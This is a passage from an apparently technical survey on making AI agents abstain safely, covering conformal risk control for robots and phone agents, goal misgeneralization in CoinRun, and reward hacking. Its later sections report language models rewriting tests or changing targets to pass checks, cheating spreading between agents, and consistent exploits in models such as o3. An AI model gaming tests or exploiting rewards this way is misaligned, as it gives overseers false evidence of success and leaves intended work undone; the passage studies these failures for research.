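Confusing the two risks can lead to a false safety claim. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) studies robot policies that work from camera images and a written instruction. At each decision, the policy proposes several candidate movements and a scorer picks the best. BOKBO then decides whether to carry out that movement, using a small network trained to predict safety violations, which were mostly cases of excessive force.

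BOKBO's threshold rule divides the number of violations the robot would have executed by the total number of calibration decisions. This limits the marginal risk, which is the share of all decisions that lead to an executed violation. But the accompanying theorem states that at most a share ε of the *executed* movements will be violations. Its proof cites the standard argument for conformal risk control, which doesn't establish that bound.

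A counterexample shows the theorem is false as stated. Without abstention, 8.6 percent of the decisions in one test suite led to violations. If the score were random and the target were 5 percent, the rule would let the robot execute about 58 percent of its decisions, because 8.6 percent of 58 percent is 5 percent. But 8.6 percent of the executed decisions would still lead to violations.

With the trained predictor, the median violation rate among executed movements was 2.7 percent at 78 percent coverage, below the 6.4 percent limit guaranteed by the threshold rule. The rate stayed at or below 5 percent in 86 percent of the random splits of the data. These results come from simulation and depend on the predictor, so a worse predictor would not match them.

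Singh and colleagues also tried disagreement among the candidate movements as the score, and the rate then stayed within 5 percent in only 12 percent of splits. They had made the candidates by adding random noise of varying strength to a single movement, so disagreement measured the strength of the noise (correlation 0.98) and was almost unrelated to violations (−0.007). An engineer who altered some of the robot's states more strongly than others could make the same mistake. When the candidates came from the policy's own randomness instead, disagreement carried some information about safety, though less than the trained predictor did.

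A single threshold can also leave some tasks poorly protected. Handling ketchup bottles caused far more violations than handling cream cheese. With one threshold for all ten tasks, the selective rate for ketchup stayed at or below 5 percent in only 71 percent of splits. Separate thresholds raised that share to 93 percent for the worst task, but each task then needs its own calibration set of at least 19 decisions, and in practice more.

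### What the consistency score contributes

The proof does not require the score to be informative. Bai and Jin likewise note that their own method is valid for any score. The guarantee comes from the labeled outcomes and exchangeability, and the quality of the score determines how often the agent can act.

We can see this by keeping the 500 calibration decisions, 90 of them wrong, and changing only the score:

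| Score | Decisions acted on | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 434 | 24 | 87% | 5.5% |
| Local consistency, as above | 300 | 24 | 60% | 8.0% |
| Random numbers | about 133 | 24 | 27% | 18% |

All three scores satisfy the guarantee for marginal risk. With the random score, the robot abstains most of the time, and the actions it does take are no more reliable than if it had never abstained. If the target applied to selective risk instead, the robot with the random score would have little choice but to abstain every time.

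With conformal risk control, the engineer no longer has to assume that wrong actions are stable less often than correct ones. The argument from stability to correctness depended on that assumption, which the engineer couldn't check from the agent's answers but can now check with the labels. If most wrong actions turn out to be stable, the count k rises quickly and the formula gives a stricter threshold, which reduces coverage but keeps the guarantee valid.

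### Phone-operating agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model called the Guardian estimates the risk of each proposed step, such as tapping "Confirm transfer". The phone executes the step if the estimate is below a calibrated threshold. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, recommends stopping, asking the user or reconsidering.

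The tests of CORA used one set of 150 tasks designed to invite harm and another that mixed these with 150 harmless tasks. The table compares CORA with AutoGLM, a phone agent, running without CORA.

| | Steps executed | Harmful, as share of all steps | Harmful, as share of executed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks: AutoGLM | 44.4% | 3.58% | 6.42% |
| Harmful tasks: CORA | 79.8% | 4.37% | 5.34% |
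| Mixture: AutoGLM | 72.2% | 1.79% | 2.48% |
| Mixture: CORA | 89.7% | 2.19% | 2.44% |

On the mixture, CORA executed many more steps at almost the same selective risk. It called the Diagnostician in 19.2 percent of steps on the harmful tasks and 0.4 percent on the harmless ones. The results for the harmful tasks are less certain. By Feng and colleagues' definitions, the last column should equal the second divided by the first. That would give 8.1 percent for AutoGLM, but the table reports 6.42 percent. The main text also calls the share of executed steps the "Goal Achievement Rate", although it doesn't measure whether the agent completed the task.

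The guarantee again covers marginal risk. Feng and colleagues tell users that a 1 percent budget means at most 1 percent of autonomous actions are harmful, but their formula divides by all proposed steps, not just the autonomous ones.

In a separate test with 1,075 held-out steps and a 5 percent target, calibration set the threshold at an estimated risk of 0.952. The phone executed 90 percent of steps, and the harm rate was 2.42 percent. In an experiment on the Diagnostician at the same threshold, 93.3 percent of steps were executed and the harm rate was 5.67 percent, above the target. This is probably because the Diagnostician let through some flagged steps, which the threshold's guarantee doesn't cover. When Feng and colleagues removed the feature that prevents on-screen text from overriding the user's goal, the system became less safe, and calibration compensated by lowering the threshold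 to 0.378, which accepts a much narrower range of risk scores.

People wrote the benchmark tasks and an automated pipeline produced the calibration data, so the two sets were not exchangeable. The 5 percent guarantee therefore doesn't formally cover the measured benchmark results.

### When the agent changes its own future states

A robot can break exchangeability by changing its route, even if the building stays the same. Suppose its decisions are all correct except in the basement, where it is consistently wrong, and 20 of the 500 calibration decisions fall there. Those 20 errors are below the limit of 24, so the robot may always act. An update then changes its choice at a single junction, and it starts taking a shortcut through the basement. If 100 of its next 500 decisions fall there, its error rate rises from 4 to 20 percent, even though the threshold and the choice it makes at each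 point in the basement are unchanged.

Abstaining has a similar effect if the robot always acted in the calibration data, because a fallback leads to different states.

Consecutive decisions also resemble each other, so 500 decisions from ten deliveries contain less information than 500 from separate deliveries. Feng and colleagues keep whole task runs together when they divide their data, which prevents near-copies from appearing in both the calibration and the test set but doesn't make the steps within a run independent. They also give more weight to calibration steps from apps that are common in actual use, but don't claim that this restores the exact guarantee.

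The original proof still holds if the robot hands over to a person at its first abstention and the engineer treats each delivery as one data point. A delivery counts as failed if the robot acts on a wrong decision before the handover. To calibrate, the engineer records complete deliveries in which the robot never abstains. Under any threshold, the robot would have behaved as recorded up to its first score below it, so the recording shows whether the delivery would have failed. A stricter threshold can only make the handover earlier, so it can't cause a failure. If the deliveries are exchangeable, the same formula applies, and up to 24 of 500 recorded deliveries may fail at the chosen threshold for a 5 percent target. However, people must finish many deliveries, and the robot has to make the recorded ones without the protection of a handover.

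### Reweighting data from a safe policy

The engineer can correct for a change in the agent's policy if nothing else changes. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with a new policy that may perform better and data from a policy known to be safe. Both policies choose actions with known probabilities. If the new policy takes an action four times as often as the safe one, each recorded instance of that action counts four times in estimating the new policy's risk.

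Suppose the safe policy turns left 80 percent of the time at a junction and right 20 percent, while the new policy does the reverse. In the safe policy's record, left turns cause harm 1 percent of the time and right turns 10 percent. The safe policy's risk is then 2.8 percent and the new policy's is 8.2 percent, so if the target is 5 percent, the engineer can't deploy the new policy as is.

Prinster and colleagues therefore mix the two by limiting the ratio between the new probabilities and the safe ones. One way to do this is to make each action's probability proportional to the smaller of the new policy's probability and β times the safe policy's. A very small β gives the safe policy and a large β the new one. In the example, the risk reaches 5 percent at β = 0.8, where the robot turns right 44 percent of the time. The full method adds a correction for limited data, as conformal risk control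 does. It also starts with a small β and increases it, stopping before the first value that fails, because the risk may rise and fall as β grows.

The method assumes that the environment stays the same. It is also hard to apply to a robot, because the robot's turns determine which junctions it reaches. The engineer could treat a whole delivery as one action, but the ratios for its steps would then multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 choices, the ratio for that delivery is about a million, so a few recorded deliveries would dominate the estimate.

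### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

Another approach drops the exchangeability assumption and adjusts the threshold during use. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, studied language models whose users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Their system keeps a weight for each of 1,000 thresholds. In each round, it draws a threshold according to the weights, answers if the consistency of five sampled responses meets that threshold, and otherwise abstains. It then lowers the weights of thresholds that lead to wrong answers and, to a lesser extent, of those that lead to abstention.

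If the system answers when the consistency score is 0.7, the user's verdict applies to every threshold up to 0.7, because the system would have given the same answer under any of them. If it abstains, it doesn't find out whether the answer was right.

The guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the questions based on the system's past behavior, but it limits selective risk only in the long run. After 15,000 rounds with 1,000 thresholds, the bound allows the number of errors to exceed the target by about 10 percent of all rounds. Performance was much better than the bound in a simulated conversation with a 10 percent target, where GPT-5.4's selective risk fell to about 11 percent after 15,000 rounds, compared with 19 percent without abstention.

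An average over the whole stream can hide poor performance on part of it. Lee and colleagues mixed two sets of questions with a target error rate of 10 percent, and the actual rate was 16 to 21 percent on the harder set and 5 to 7 percent on the easier one. In another test, they replaced the consistency score with random noise half the time. The system still moved toward its target but abstained more and took longer, as we would expect if the score affects only efficiency.

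### A running test for each threshold

A hospital that allows at most 5 percent of released answers to be wrong may not want to wait for the error rate to average out over the long run. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) addresses language models that an organization keeps retraining while it uses them. An automatic verifier marks each answer right or wrong, and the score is again the agreement among five sampled answers.

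Their test works like a series of bets. For each threshold, the system starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the threshold is safe. With a 5 percent target and the largest bet the method allows, each round changes the stake as follows:

- If the threshold would release a correct answer, the stake grows by 2.6 percent.
- If it would release a wrong answer, the stake halves.
- If it would abstain, the stake stays the same.

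When exactly 5 percent of released answers are wrong, the gains and losses cancel on average. When more are wrong, the stake tends to shrink. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 times its original size is at most 1 in 20 in either case. Reaching that level is therefore strong evidence that the threshold is safe, and the system can check the stake after every round without weakening the test. It takes 116 correct answers to get there without a mistake, and each mistake adds about 27 to the number needed.

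The system tests 15 thresholds at once, so it requires more evidence for each. It adjusts the size of its bets based on past results. It uses the most permissive threshold that has passed, and abstains if none has. The test doesn't require exchangeability, because each bet only has to be placed before its outcome. Evidence can still become outdated when the model changes, so one version of the method periodically restarts.

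Khosravi and Huo tested four models on five sets of questions during live retraining, with error limits between 15 and 40 percent. In 100 reshuffled replays, the error rate never exceeded the limit, and the system released at least half of its answers. The method also stayed within the limit on 16 deliberately difficult orderings of questions, but it refused to release any answers on 9 of them. This contradicts the abstract's claim that the method avoided refusing in every setting.

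A system can start from complete abstention only if the verifier checks the withheld answers. That is easy for a written answer but not for a robot, which can't find out where a turn would have led without taking it. The engineer would need a simulator or a person to judge the turns the robot didn't take.

### Labels from a faulty reward

All of these methods assume the labels are correct. If the labels come from a reward that captures the intended goal badly, the guarantee applies to the reward rather than the intended goal. For example, if the labels count a delivery as correct whenever the parcel reaches the address shown, the robot whose parcels carry return addresses could pass with no errors in 500 decisions.

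Partly wrong labels do proportionate damage. In the earlier example, the robot acts on 300 of the 500 decisions, and the labels mark 24 as wrong. Suppose 60 of the other 276 actions earned full reward but broke a vase. The true number of errors is then 84, which is 16.8 percent of all decisions and 28 percent of actions, yet the formula still certifies 5 percent. In general,

true marginal risk ≤ α + share of decisions acted on wrongly but labeled right

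An overly strict definition of an error can also distort the result. Singh and colleagues found that a common force limit of 50 newtons classed 45 percent of candidate movements as violations, along with 92 percent of expert demonstrations with a pack of butter. When they based the limits on what experts normally do, the violation rate fell to 8.6 percent, although the robot's movements had not changed.

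Automatic labels are convenient but may be less accurate than the target requires. Lee and colleagues used a small language model for feedback, and its verdicts matched human ones on 91.7 percent of a sample of answers. Because they disagreed on the other 8.3 percent, a measured error rate of 5 percent could differ noticeably from the true rate. Khosravi and Huo state that their guarantee holds only with respect to the verifier, and that other harms need separate safeguards. For example, a hospital verifier that checks only dosages and citations would pass an answer that gives a correct dose for the wrong disease.

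The engineer can estimate the missing term by having people who know the intended goal review a random sample of actions labeled as right. If they review 59 actions and find none mislabeled, the formula used earlier for flawless deliveries gives 95 percent confidence that at most 5 percent of such actions are mislabeled. That would bound the true error rate at roughly 10 percent. The engineer has to repeat the review when the agent trains further on the same reward, because training favors whatever the reward wrongly counts as success.

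## Agents that consistently pursue the wrong goal

Suppose that every parcel in the delivery robot's training was addressed to the west office. The reward was accurate, since the robot received it only when a parcel reached the address on its label, and the robot learned to earn it almost every time. But the goals "take the parcel to its address" and "take the parcel west" led to identical behavior in training, so the robot could have learned either. Its behavior won't reveal which one it learned until it has to deliver a parcel addressed to the east office.

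If the robot carries that parcel west, its behavior is an example of goal misgeneralization. An agent that exploits a faulty reward scores well on the training reward but badly on the intended goal, whereas this robot does badly on both once the situation changes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows in general terms that goal misgeneralization may result from training in an environment that doesn't distinguish between goals.

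### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which used CoinRun, the game from Kenton and colleagues' experiments. The agent starts at the left of each level, faces monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 such levels, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

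Success rates can hide this failure. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a similar agent on 50,000 levels, and it collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of them. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50 percent, so the trained agent was apparently picking up most coins in passing. In one level, the agent reached the wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind the agent.

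Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent responded to. Their training algorithm, PPO, trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate future reward. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When they made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. So the actor had learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

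An agent in an unfamiliar situation may behave erratically, which a consistency test could detect, or it may competently pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) shows both outcomes in an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the correct order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner competently and did far worse than an agent acting at random. The agent's observations included its past rewards, so it could have used the penalties it received.

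In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured how consistently agents choose between objects. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular color and shape in mazes, some with one target and some with two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. They used some of the results to give each object a score for each agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would more often reach first in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, although nothing in training required the agents to have stable preferences among unfamiliar objects.

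### Asking for help

An agent that can't tell which goal is intended could ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent with the coin at the wall and a second, the mentor, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever it asked for help, the mentor chose its action for that step.

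The agent asked for help when it was unsure what to do. Trinh and colleagues tried five measures of uncertainty: the probability of the most likely action, the probability of the action the agent had sampled, the raw network outputs behind each of these, and the entropy of all the action probabilities. They set the thresholds from the training levels. For example, the agent might ask whenever its highest action probability fell below the 20th percentile of its training values, which made it ask in about 20 percent of steps.

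The agent did better with each of the five measures than it did without help, and no measure was significantly better than the others. But the agent seldom asked for help when it came across the misplaced coin. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin. This is probably because reaching the coin ended every training level, so the agent had no experience of being at the wall with the level still going.

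Asking at random steps did significantly better than all five measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked because they fell throughout the level, including before the agent had passed the coin. They also tried Deep SVDD, a detector that learns what familiar observations have in common and scores new ones by how far they deviate. It did about as well as random asking when applied to the agent's internal features, but barely beat the confidence measures when applied to the raw image, perhaps because a coin takes up very few pixels.

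A follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), *Getting by Goal Misgeneralization with a Little Help from an Expert*, changed what happens after a request. As Plaut describes it, the mentor now keeps control until the end of the level. Random asking became a decision at the start of each level, with a fixed probability of handing over. Two simple methods were the best:

- **MaxProb** asks when the probability of the most likely action falls below a threshold.
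- **Heuristic** asks with a small fixed probability at every step, whatever the agent sees.

More elaborate detectors, including Deep SVDD and an ensemble, did not beat random asking.

Heuristic is more likely to ask for help in levels that last longer. With a constant probability of 0.2 percent per step, the agent would ask in 10 percent of levels that it finishes in 50 steps and in 86 percent of levels that last 1,000 steps. Levels end early when the agent happens to hit the coin, but not when it is stuck at the wall. A late request also helps more in the new design, because the mentor can go all the way back for the coin instead of taking a single step. That may be why MaxProb did better than in the earlier study.

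Plaut points out that Heuristic works only because the wrong goal is harmless in CoinRun, where the agent loses nothing but time by running to the wall. Plaut suggests a version of the game in which reaching the wrong goal kills the agent, so it could not safely wait to see whether the level ends. Even in the harmless version, Plaut describes all these methods as moderately successful at best.

### Whether the network registers the coin

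Trinh and colleagues trained two helper policies directly on the test levels to find out how much better the requests could be. At each step, a helper decided whether the agent or the mentor should act. One helper received the screen image, while the other received only the features the agent's network computed from it.

| What the helper saw | Asked with the coin visible | Asked with no coin visible |
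|---|---|---|
| The image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first helper called the mentor when a coin appeared. The second asked less often with a coin in view than without one, and tended to ask near ledges, where the agent had to decide whether and how far to jump. Many coins lay on ledges, so asking there worked well without any information about the coin. Both helpers did far better than every other method, and better than the mentor playing alone. Neither is practical, because a developer who could train a helper on the test levels could also train the agent on them.

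Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features don't represent the coin. In training, going right was enough to earn the reward, so PPO put no pressure on the network to track the coin. Any method that uses those features, or the action probabilities computed from them, to decide when to ask for help would then lack information about the coin.

The inference is plausible but indirect. The second helper may have settled on ledges because they were easy to learn, even if the features held a little information about the coin. A more direct test would train a simple classifier to tell from the features whether a coin is in view. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) did something similar for Atari games and found that the features of PPO agents were a poor guide to the state of the game, though it calls these results preliminary. However, Langosco and colleagues calculated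 how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see, and their agent missed the visible coin less often, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behavior.

The problem also occurs outside the moved-coin tests. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared ways of deciding when to ask for help in 19 environments, where the test tasks differed from the training tasks in ways such as difficulty, maze size or block color. They also trained helpers on the test tasks. In 15 of the 19 environments, helpers that saw the raw observation did better than those that saw only the agent's features or action probabilities. Among the methods that didn't need the test tasks, asking at random again did surprisingly well, and no method came first in more than three environments. An agent trained only to do a task by itself seems to acquire little usable information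 about when it needs help.

### Consistency where the agent is blind

None of these studies measured local consistency. They measured confidence, which is how strongly the network favors an action in a single state, and a network can strongly favor "left" in one state and "right" a few centimeters away. But an agent's insensitivity to a feature affects both confidence and local consistency, and we can calculate the effect on local consistency exactly.

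Let h(s) be the features that the network computes from state s, so that the policy is π(s) = g(h(s)) for some function g. If h does not depend on the coin, then two states that differ only in the coin's position have the same features and therefore the same action. A consistency test that compares such states gives the agent a perfect score, even though the agent has failed to learn about the coin.

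Suppose the robot on the office grid of four columns and three rows trained only on west parcels. It learned the correct moves for them but ignores the label, so it makes the same moves with an east parcel and stops at the west office. We test it in column 3 of the middle row and compare it with the agent that is always correct.

| | Correct agent | Agent that ignores the label |
|---|---|---|
| West parcel: chosen move | left (correct) | left (correct) |
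| West parcel: neighbors that agree | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| East parcel: chosen move | right (correct) | left (**wrong**) |
| East parcel: neighbors that agree | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Connected region, with either parcel | 6 states | 11 states |

The agent that ignores the label scores higher on every measure. With an east parcel, it makes the same wrong move in 75 percent of neighboring states, while the other agent makes the same correct move in only 50 percent. If an engineer let each agent act only when it would make the same move in at least 70 percent of neighboring states, the rule would stop the correct agent and send the other one to the wrong office.

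Checking past outcomes doesn't help if the engineer checks only west parcels, because the robot handles all of those correctly. The asking-for-help theorems don't protect this robot either, because a detector built on the robot's own features would leave out the label and classify an east parcel as familiar.

A CoinRun agent that ignores the coin isn't equally consistent everywhere. Its choice between walking and jumping presumably changes near ledges and monsters, because those affected its reward in training. Its consistency score would then be low in places that require skillful movement, and the agent would abstain there. The score would stay high on an open stretch of floor with the coin just behind the agent, where the agent can move easily but pursues the wrong goal.

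### Moving the features that matter

A tester can reply that the nearby states were badly chosen. The tester can make a change that should alter the agent's action, such as swapping the label on the parcel, rather than one that should not. If the agent still acts the same way, that is evidence of a fault.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent trained in a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The policy was a decision tree, which people can read, and the tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. The paper then uses test levels with the goal and the lava in other places. Reading the policy is a good way to find out which objects to move in a test, but it isn't possible for most large networks or for a vendor's policy that can't be inspected.

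If the policy can't be read, someone has to know which features matter. Shah and colleagues note that many features stay fixed throughout training, and any of them could matter. They imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to schedule a user's meetings with friends in restaurants. Its developers would have had to think of varying whether there was a pandemic.

It is also hard to predict which features an agent will learn to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, following the color. Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than color. They could also keep goals from a first stage of training after a second stage had rewarded something else. A tester who knew only the final training task would have missed the first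 stage's influence.

The tester also has to know how the action should change, which depends on the state. At the start of a CoinRun level, the coin is always to the right, so moving it needn't change the agent's first steps. On the office grid, moving down from the top row is correct for both parcels. A tester who swapped labels only there would see the same move from the correct robot and the one that ignores labels. The tester has to swap labels where the two goals require different moves, and finding those places requires knowing the task well.

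Someone who knows which features to move in a test can often vary them earlier, during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, their agent became much better at pursuing it. Small variations may not be enough, though. They also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, placing the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner. The agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. A test with moved features can therefore still help check whether varied training has worked, or examine a policy that somebody else trained.

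Another approach, which Shah and colleagues suggest, is to train several models that all fit the training data and ask a person when the models disagree. This works only if the models don't all make the same mistake. The ensemble in Czempin and colleagues' experiment may have failed because networks with the same training tend to learn the same shortcut.

Armstrong and colleagues designed an algorithm, ACE, to look for different goals. It compared the training levels with images, collected without rewards, from 50 levels where the coin had been moved. It produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at a typical image for each and chose the coin. After further training with that reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent. When nobody chose and the agent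 pursued the average of both rewards, it collected the coin in 65.42 percent of levels.

So one answer about the goal replaced a mentor's advice on many separate actions. But ACE is proprietary, and this test covers only one game, in which two pictures were enough to show the difference between the goals. ACE also needed images from the new levels before the agent could adapt to them, so it would not help a robot whose first unfamiliar situation is already dangerous.

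## Reward hacking and training for consistency

The CoinRun agent's reward was accurate, so more training with the coin in new places could correct its mistake. More training doesn't help with reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the reward, because training reinforces whatever earned the reward.

### How training stabilizes an exploit

Suppose the delivery robot earns its reward by scanning a parcel's label at the right door. The designers expected it to wait there and hand over the parcel, but it can also scan the label and drive off with the parcel still on board. Waiting delays the next delivery, so handing over the parcel earns slightly less than driving off.

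| Action | Training reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Scan, wait and hand over | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Scan and leave | 1.0 | 0 |

The robot can be in any of ten positions near the door. It has handed over many parcels and correctly estimates that this earns a reward of 0.8 in every position. It has rarely tried leaving, so its estimates for leaving are haphazard, ranging from 0.05 to 0.95 across the positions in steps of 0.1. In each round of training, it tries leaving once in every position, and each estimate for leaving moves halfway toward the actual reward of 1. Between rounds, the robot chooses the action with the higher estimate. We test it in the position where its estimate for leaving started at 0.85.

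| Rounds of training | Positions where it leaves | Margin in the test position | Average training reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 10 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 4 of 10 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 8 of 10 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0 |

From the start, the robot chooses to leave when it is in the test position. The share of positions where it makes the same choice rises from 20 to 100 percent, while the average true value falls from 0.64 to 0. The margin also grows, which would tend to increase the certified radius.

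The majority share is the percentage of positions in which the robot takes its most common action, whichever action that is. During training, it falls from 80 to 60 percent, returns to 80 and then reaches 100. Between the first 80 percent and the second, the most common action changes from handing over the parcel to keeping it. The temporary dip is the only warning, and an engineer who tests the robot only after training won't see it.

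The exploit spreads in this example because the robot tries it everywhere. A neural network needs fewer attempts because it uses the same weights for different positions, so a reward in one can raise its estimates in others. But the agent still has to find the exploit at least once. *SimHack* (2026) reports that giving a language model more attempts at each coding problem can make reward hacking start earlier, probably because the model is then more likely to find a rare exploit that training can reinforce.

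### How uniformly trained agents use exploits

To measure how consistent an exploit is, researchers need to know each action's true value as well as its reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which both are easy to compute. A language model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives a file for its solution and a file that tests it, and can edit both. The model earns a reward if the test passes, and the researchers check the arithmetic separately.

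The table shows how often two of the trained models passed the test without solving the problem.

| Model | Hacks in its most likely response | Hacks with random sampling | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 96.3% | 85.0% | Rewrote the test in over 99.9% of hacks |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 60.7% | 60.0% | Changed the target in every hack |

Each model had settled on one method. As hacking spread, the models also got worse at the actual arithmetic, and some stopped using solutions they had found earlier.

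The larger model had first learned from 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. Khalifa and colleagues had kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2 percent of these were hacks. When they removed the hacks and repeated the training, hacking stayed near zero. Only two of the eight models that skipped this step and went straight to reinforcement learning learned to hack, and Llama 3.1 8B did not, even after training on the solutions that included hacks.

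An agent can cheat consistently on one task even if it rarely cheats on average. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that an early version of OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of runs across one large set of tasks. In another set, where the model could see the entire scoring function, it hacked in every run of one task. An engineer who knew only the 0.7 percent figure would greatly underestimate how often the model cheated on that task.

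In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for two Claude models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that hacking mostly increased with task difficulty, and that models with a memory of earlier games tended to keep hacking once they had started.

Reinforcement learning itself seems to increase the tendency to exploit tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four models before and after further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. All four exploited their tasks more often after the training, by 32 to 170 percent. On average, exploit rates rose by 301 percent on coding tasks and 43 percent on others. The rise may have been larger on coding tasks because much of the training used coding problems.

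### Cheating that spreads between agents

An engineer might look for exploits by giving several agents the same task and comparing what they do. This works poorly if the agents can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80 percent of which used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In some experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' programs, labeled to show which ones the automatic check had accepted.

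| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| An empty team record | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |

Agents with an empty record cheated at a high rate because of one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid removed that sentence, only 4 of 68 of these agents cheated.

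Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. A teammate's program shows an agent that cheating is possible and how to do it, even when the reviewer has rejected the program.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabeled work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters grew from 11 percent to 30 percent over the next three rounds, but reached only 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

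These results show that agreement between such agents can mean little. If four agents each cheated 7 percent of the time independently, all four would cheat in about one case in 42,000, but if all four have seen an accepted cheat and each cheats 94 percent of the time, they all cheat in 78 percent of cases. Different code isn't a sign of independence either, because in the experiment where Vaid checked, every cheating agent had written its own program.

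The cheating did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments covered only programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

### Rewarding the majority answer

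Agreement can also be the reward itself. Developers use it to train language models on questions whose answers nobody has supplied. The method, often called test-time reinforcement learning, works as follows:

1. The model answers each question many times, with some randomness.
2. The most frequent answer serves as the label for that question.
3. Every response with that answer earns 1, and every other response earns 0.
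4. The model trains on these rewards, and the process starts again.

This shows what happens when consistency, here between repeated answers, becomes a training target. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate how far one round could raise the probability p of the majority answer:

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the previous version of the model. If e^(1/β) is 2, each round doubles the odds of the majority answer. An answer that starts at 40 percent would rise to 57, 73, 84, 91 and 96 percent in five rounds. Real updates change the probabilities in the same direction, but by less. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

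The method can still improve accuracy considerably. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested it on four sets of mathematics problems in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. The last column of the table shows their modified version, TTRL-Guard.

| Model | Average accuracy before | After majority reward | After TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
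| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% |

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), rewarding a model for giving its own most common answer raised its accuracy on new problems to a peak of roughly twice the starting level. With two of the three training sets, that peak matched the accuracy reached by training on the correct answers.

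Most of the gain comes from questions the model could already answer. If it answers a question correctly in 60 percent of its attempts, majority training can raise that to nearly 100 percent. *CoRE* (2026) adds that training can help even when the majority answer is wrong, because wrong answers are often scattered. Wrong answers that differ from the majority answer receive no reward, so training still discourages them.

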